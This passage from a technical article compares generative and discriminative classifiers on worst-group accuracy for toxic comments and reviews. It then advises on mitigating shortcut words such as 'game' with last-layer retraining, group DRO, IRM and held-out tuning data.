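for each label $y$, where $x_{<i}$ stands for the words before $x_i$, and picks the label that makes the text most likely.

Four of the five benchmarks Li, Kumar and Pathak used consist of images. On the fifth, the *WILDS* comments, with all models trained from scratch, the generative classifier reached 61.4% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 53.3% for ordinary discriminative training. But its average accuracy was lower, at 79.8% compared with 90.6%. A classifier that labeled more comments toxic could show a similar pattern, because most comments are not toxic and the worst group may consist of toxic ones. Li, Kumar and Pathak argue that their classifier does better on the worst group than expected from its average accuracy, but someone sorting reviews would still give up a lot of average accuracy for that gain.

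Kasa and colleagues found the opposite on the same comments. They compared the worst-group accuracies of BERT, GPT-2 used as a generative classifier, and a GPT-2 variant that reads the text before predicting the label.

| Model size | BERT | GPT-2, generative | GPT-2, label after the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million parameters | 38.1% | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| 30.3 million | 43.3% | 27.1% | 52.9% |
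| 120.4 million | 42.2% | 36.7% | 54.0% |
| Pretrained | 44.8% | 32.8% | 40.6% |

The model that scored 0.0% had an overall accuracy of 88.6% and a weighted F1 score of 0.833. If 88.6% of the comments were harmless, a classifier that called every comment harmless would get exactly those scores, so the 0.0% is probably not evidence of a shortcut. The larger generative models are a fairer comparison, and they also did worse than BERT.

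The earlier experiment with slang and mock-Shakespearean film reviews is more relevant to sentiment, and the generative classifier failed almost completely on the worst group in that experiment. Kasa and colleagues also found that adding irrelevant inputs to their artificial data reduced a generative network's performance to near chance but hardly affected a discriminative one. Reviews contain many words unrelated to the opinion, so modeling all of them may be a disadvantage. Switching to a generative classifier is therefore not a reliable fix for a lopsided review dataset.

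### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends on whether the word is relevant to the opinion. When a spurious feature is known and irrelevant, as with "game", He recommends breaking the correlation. Words such as "not" and "cheap" need more care because they can be necessary to the opinion. In an experiment on MNLI, He and colleagues removed the label's correlation with two features: punctuation added to the text and high word overlap. The model then handled texts without the punctuation well, but its accuracy still changed when the overlap was low. Similarly, a classifier trained to ignore "cheap" could be unable to interpret phrases that contain the word.

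For "game", last-layer retraining is probably the right first step if a developer can find a few hundred favorable game reviews. It is quick, and the four-cell test will show whether it is enough. If it isn't, group DRO can use these counterexamples to train the whole network, provided there are enough of them that the network can't simply memorize them. The residual method is an alternative when the word list is reliable but counterexamples are scarce.

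Constraining the parameters is a sensible choice when the developer suspects a shortcut but can't name it. It could be combined with last-layer retraining, though Chew and colleagues tested the two only separately. IRM is worth trying only if the suspect words correlate with sentiment more strongly in some sources than in others, and the Amazon sentence files don't record sources. For an instruction-following language model, inoculation prompting is easy enough to test alongside ordinary fine-tuning.

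Almost all of these methods have a setting to tune, and the setting that keeps the shortcut scores better on ordinary held-out accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that even methods that train without group labels usually use them for tuning. They advise developers who have such labeled examples to train on them too. They themselves tune the penalty on half of the examples, then refit the last layer on all of them. Developers who do this need separate reviews for the final test.

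The remaining counterexamples should stay in the training data whatever the method. He reports that in a paraphrase-recognition experiment, removing the examples that contradicted a shortcut lowered accuracy on a difficult test by 7.7 points, while removing random examples lowered it by 1.6. The 58 positive sentences with "game" are too few to balance the dataset, but they are the dataset's only direct evidence that people can praise a game.
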